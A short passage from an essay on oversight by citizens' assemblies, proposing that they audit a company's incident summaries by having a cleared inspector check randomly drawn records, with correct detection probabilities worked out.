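Secrecy is harder to deal with because it also affects reviewing conduct, one of the tasks Xiyue would give to assemblies. To judge whether a company responded properly to an incident, members may need to see security flaws or test results that would help an attacker. If officials or the company give them a summary instead, the people under review influence the evidence.

Assembly members could keep some control without reading the secret files. Suppose a company has 100 incident records, and its summary misdescribes five of them. The assembly could draw 20 record numbers by lot and ask an inspector with security clearance to compare those records with the summary. The chance of finding at least one of the five is about 68 per cent, or about 93 per cent with 40 records. This only works if the company has handed over a complete list of its incidents, so somebody with legal powers would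 have to check for missing ones.
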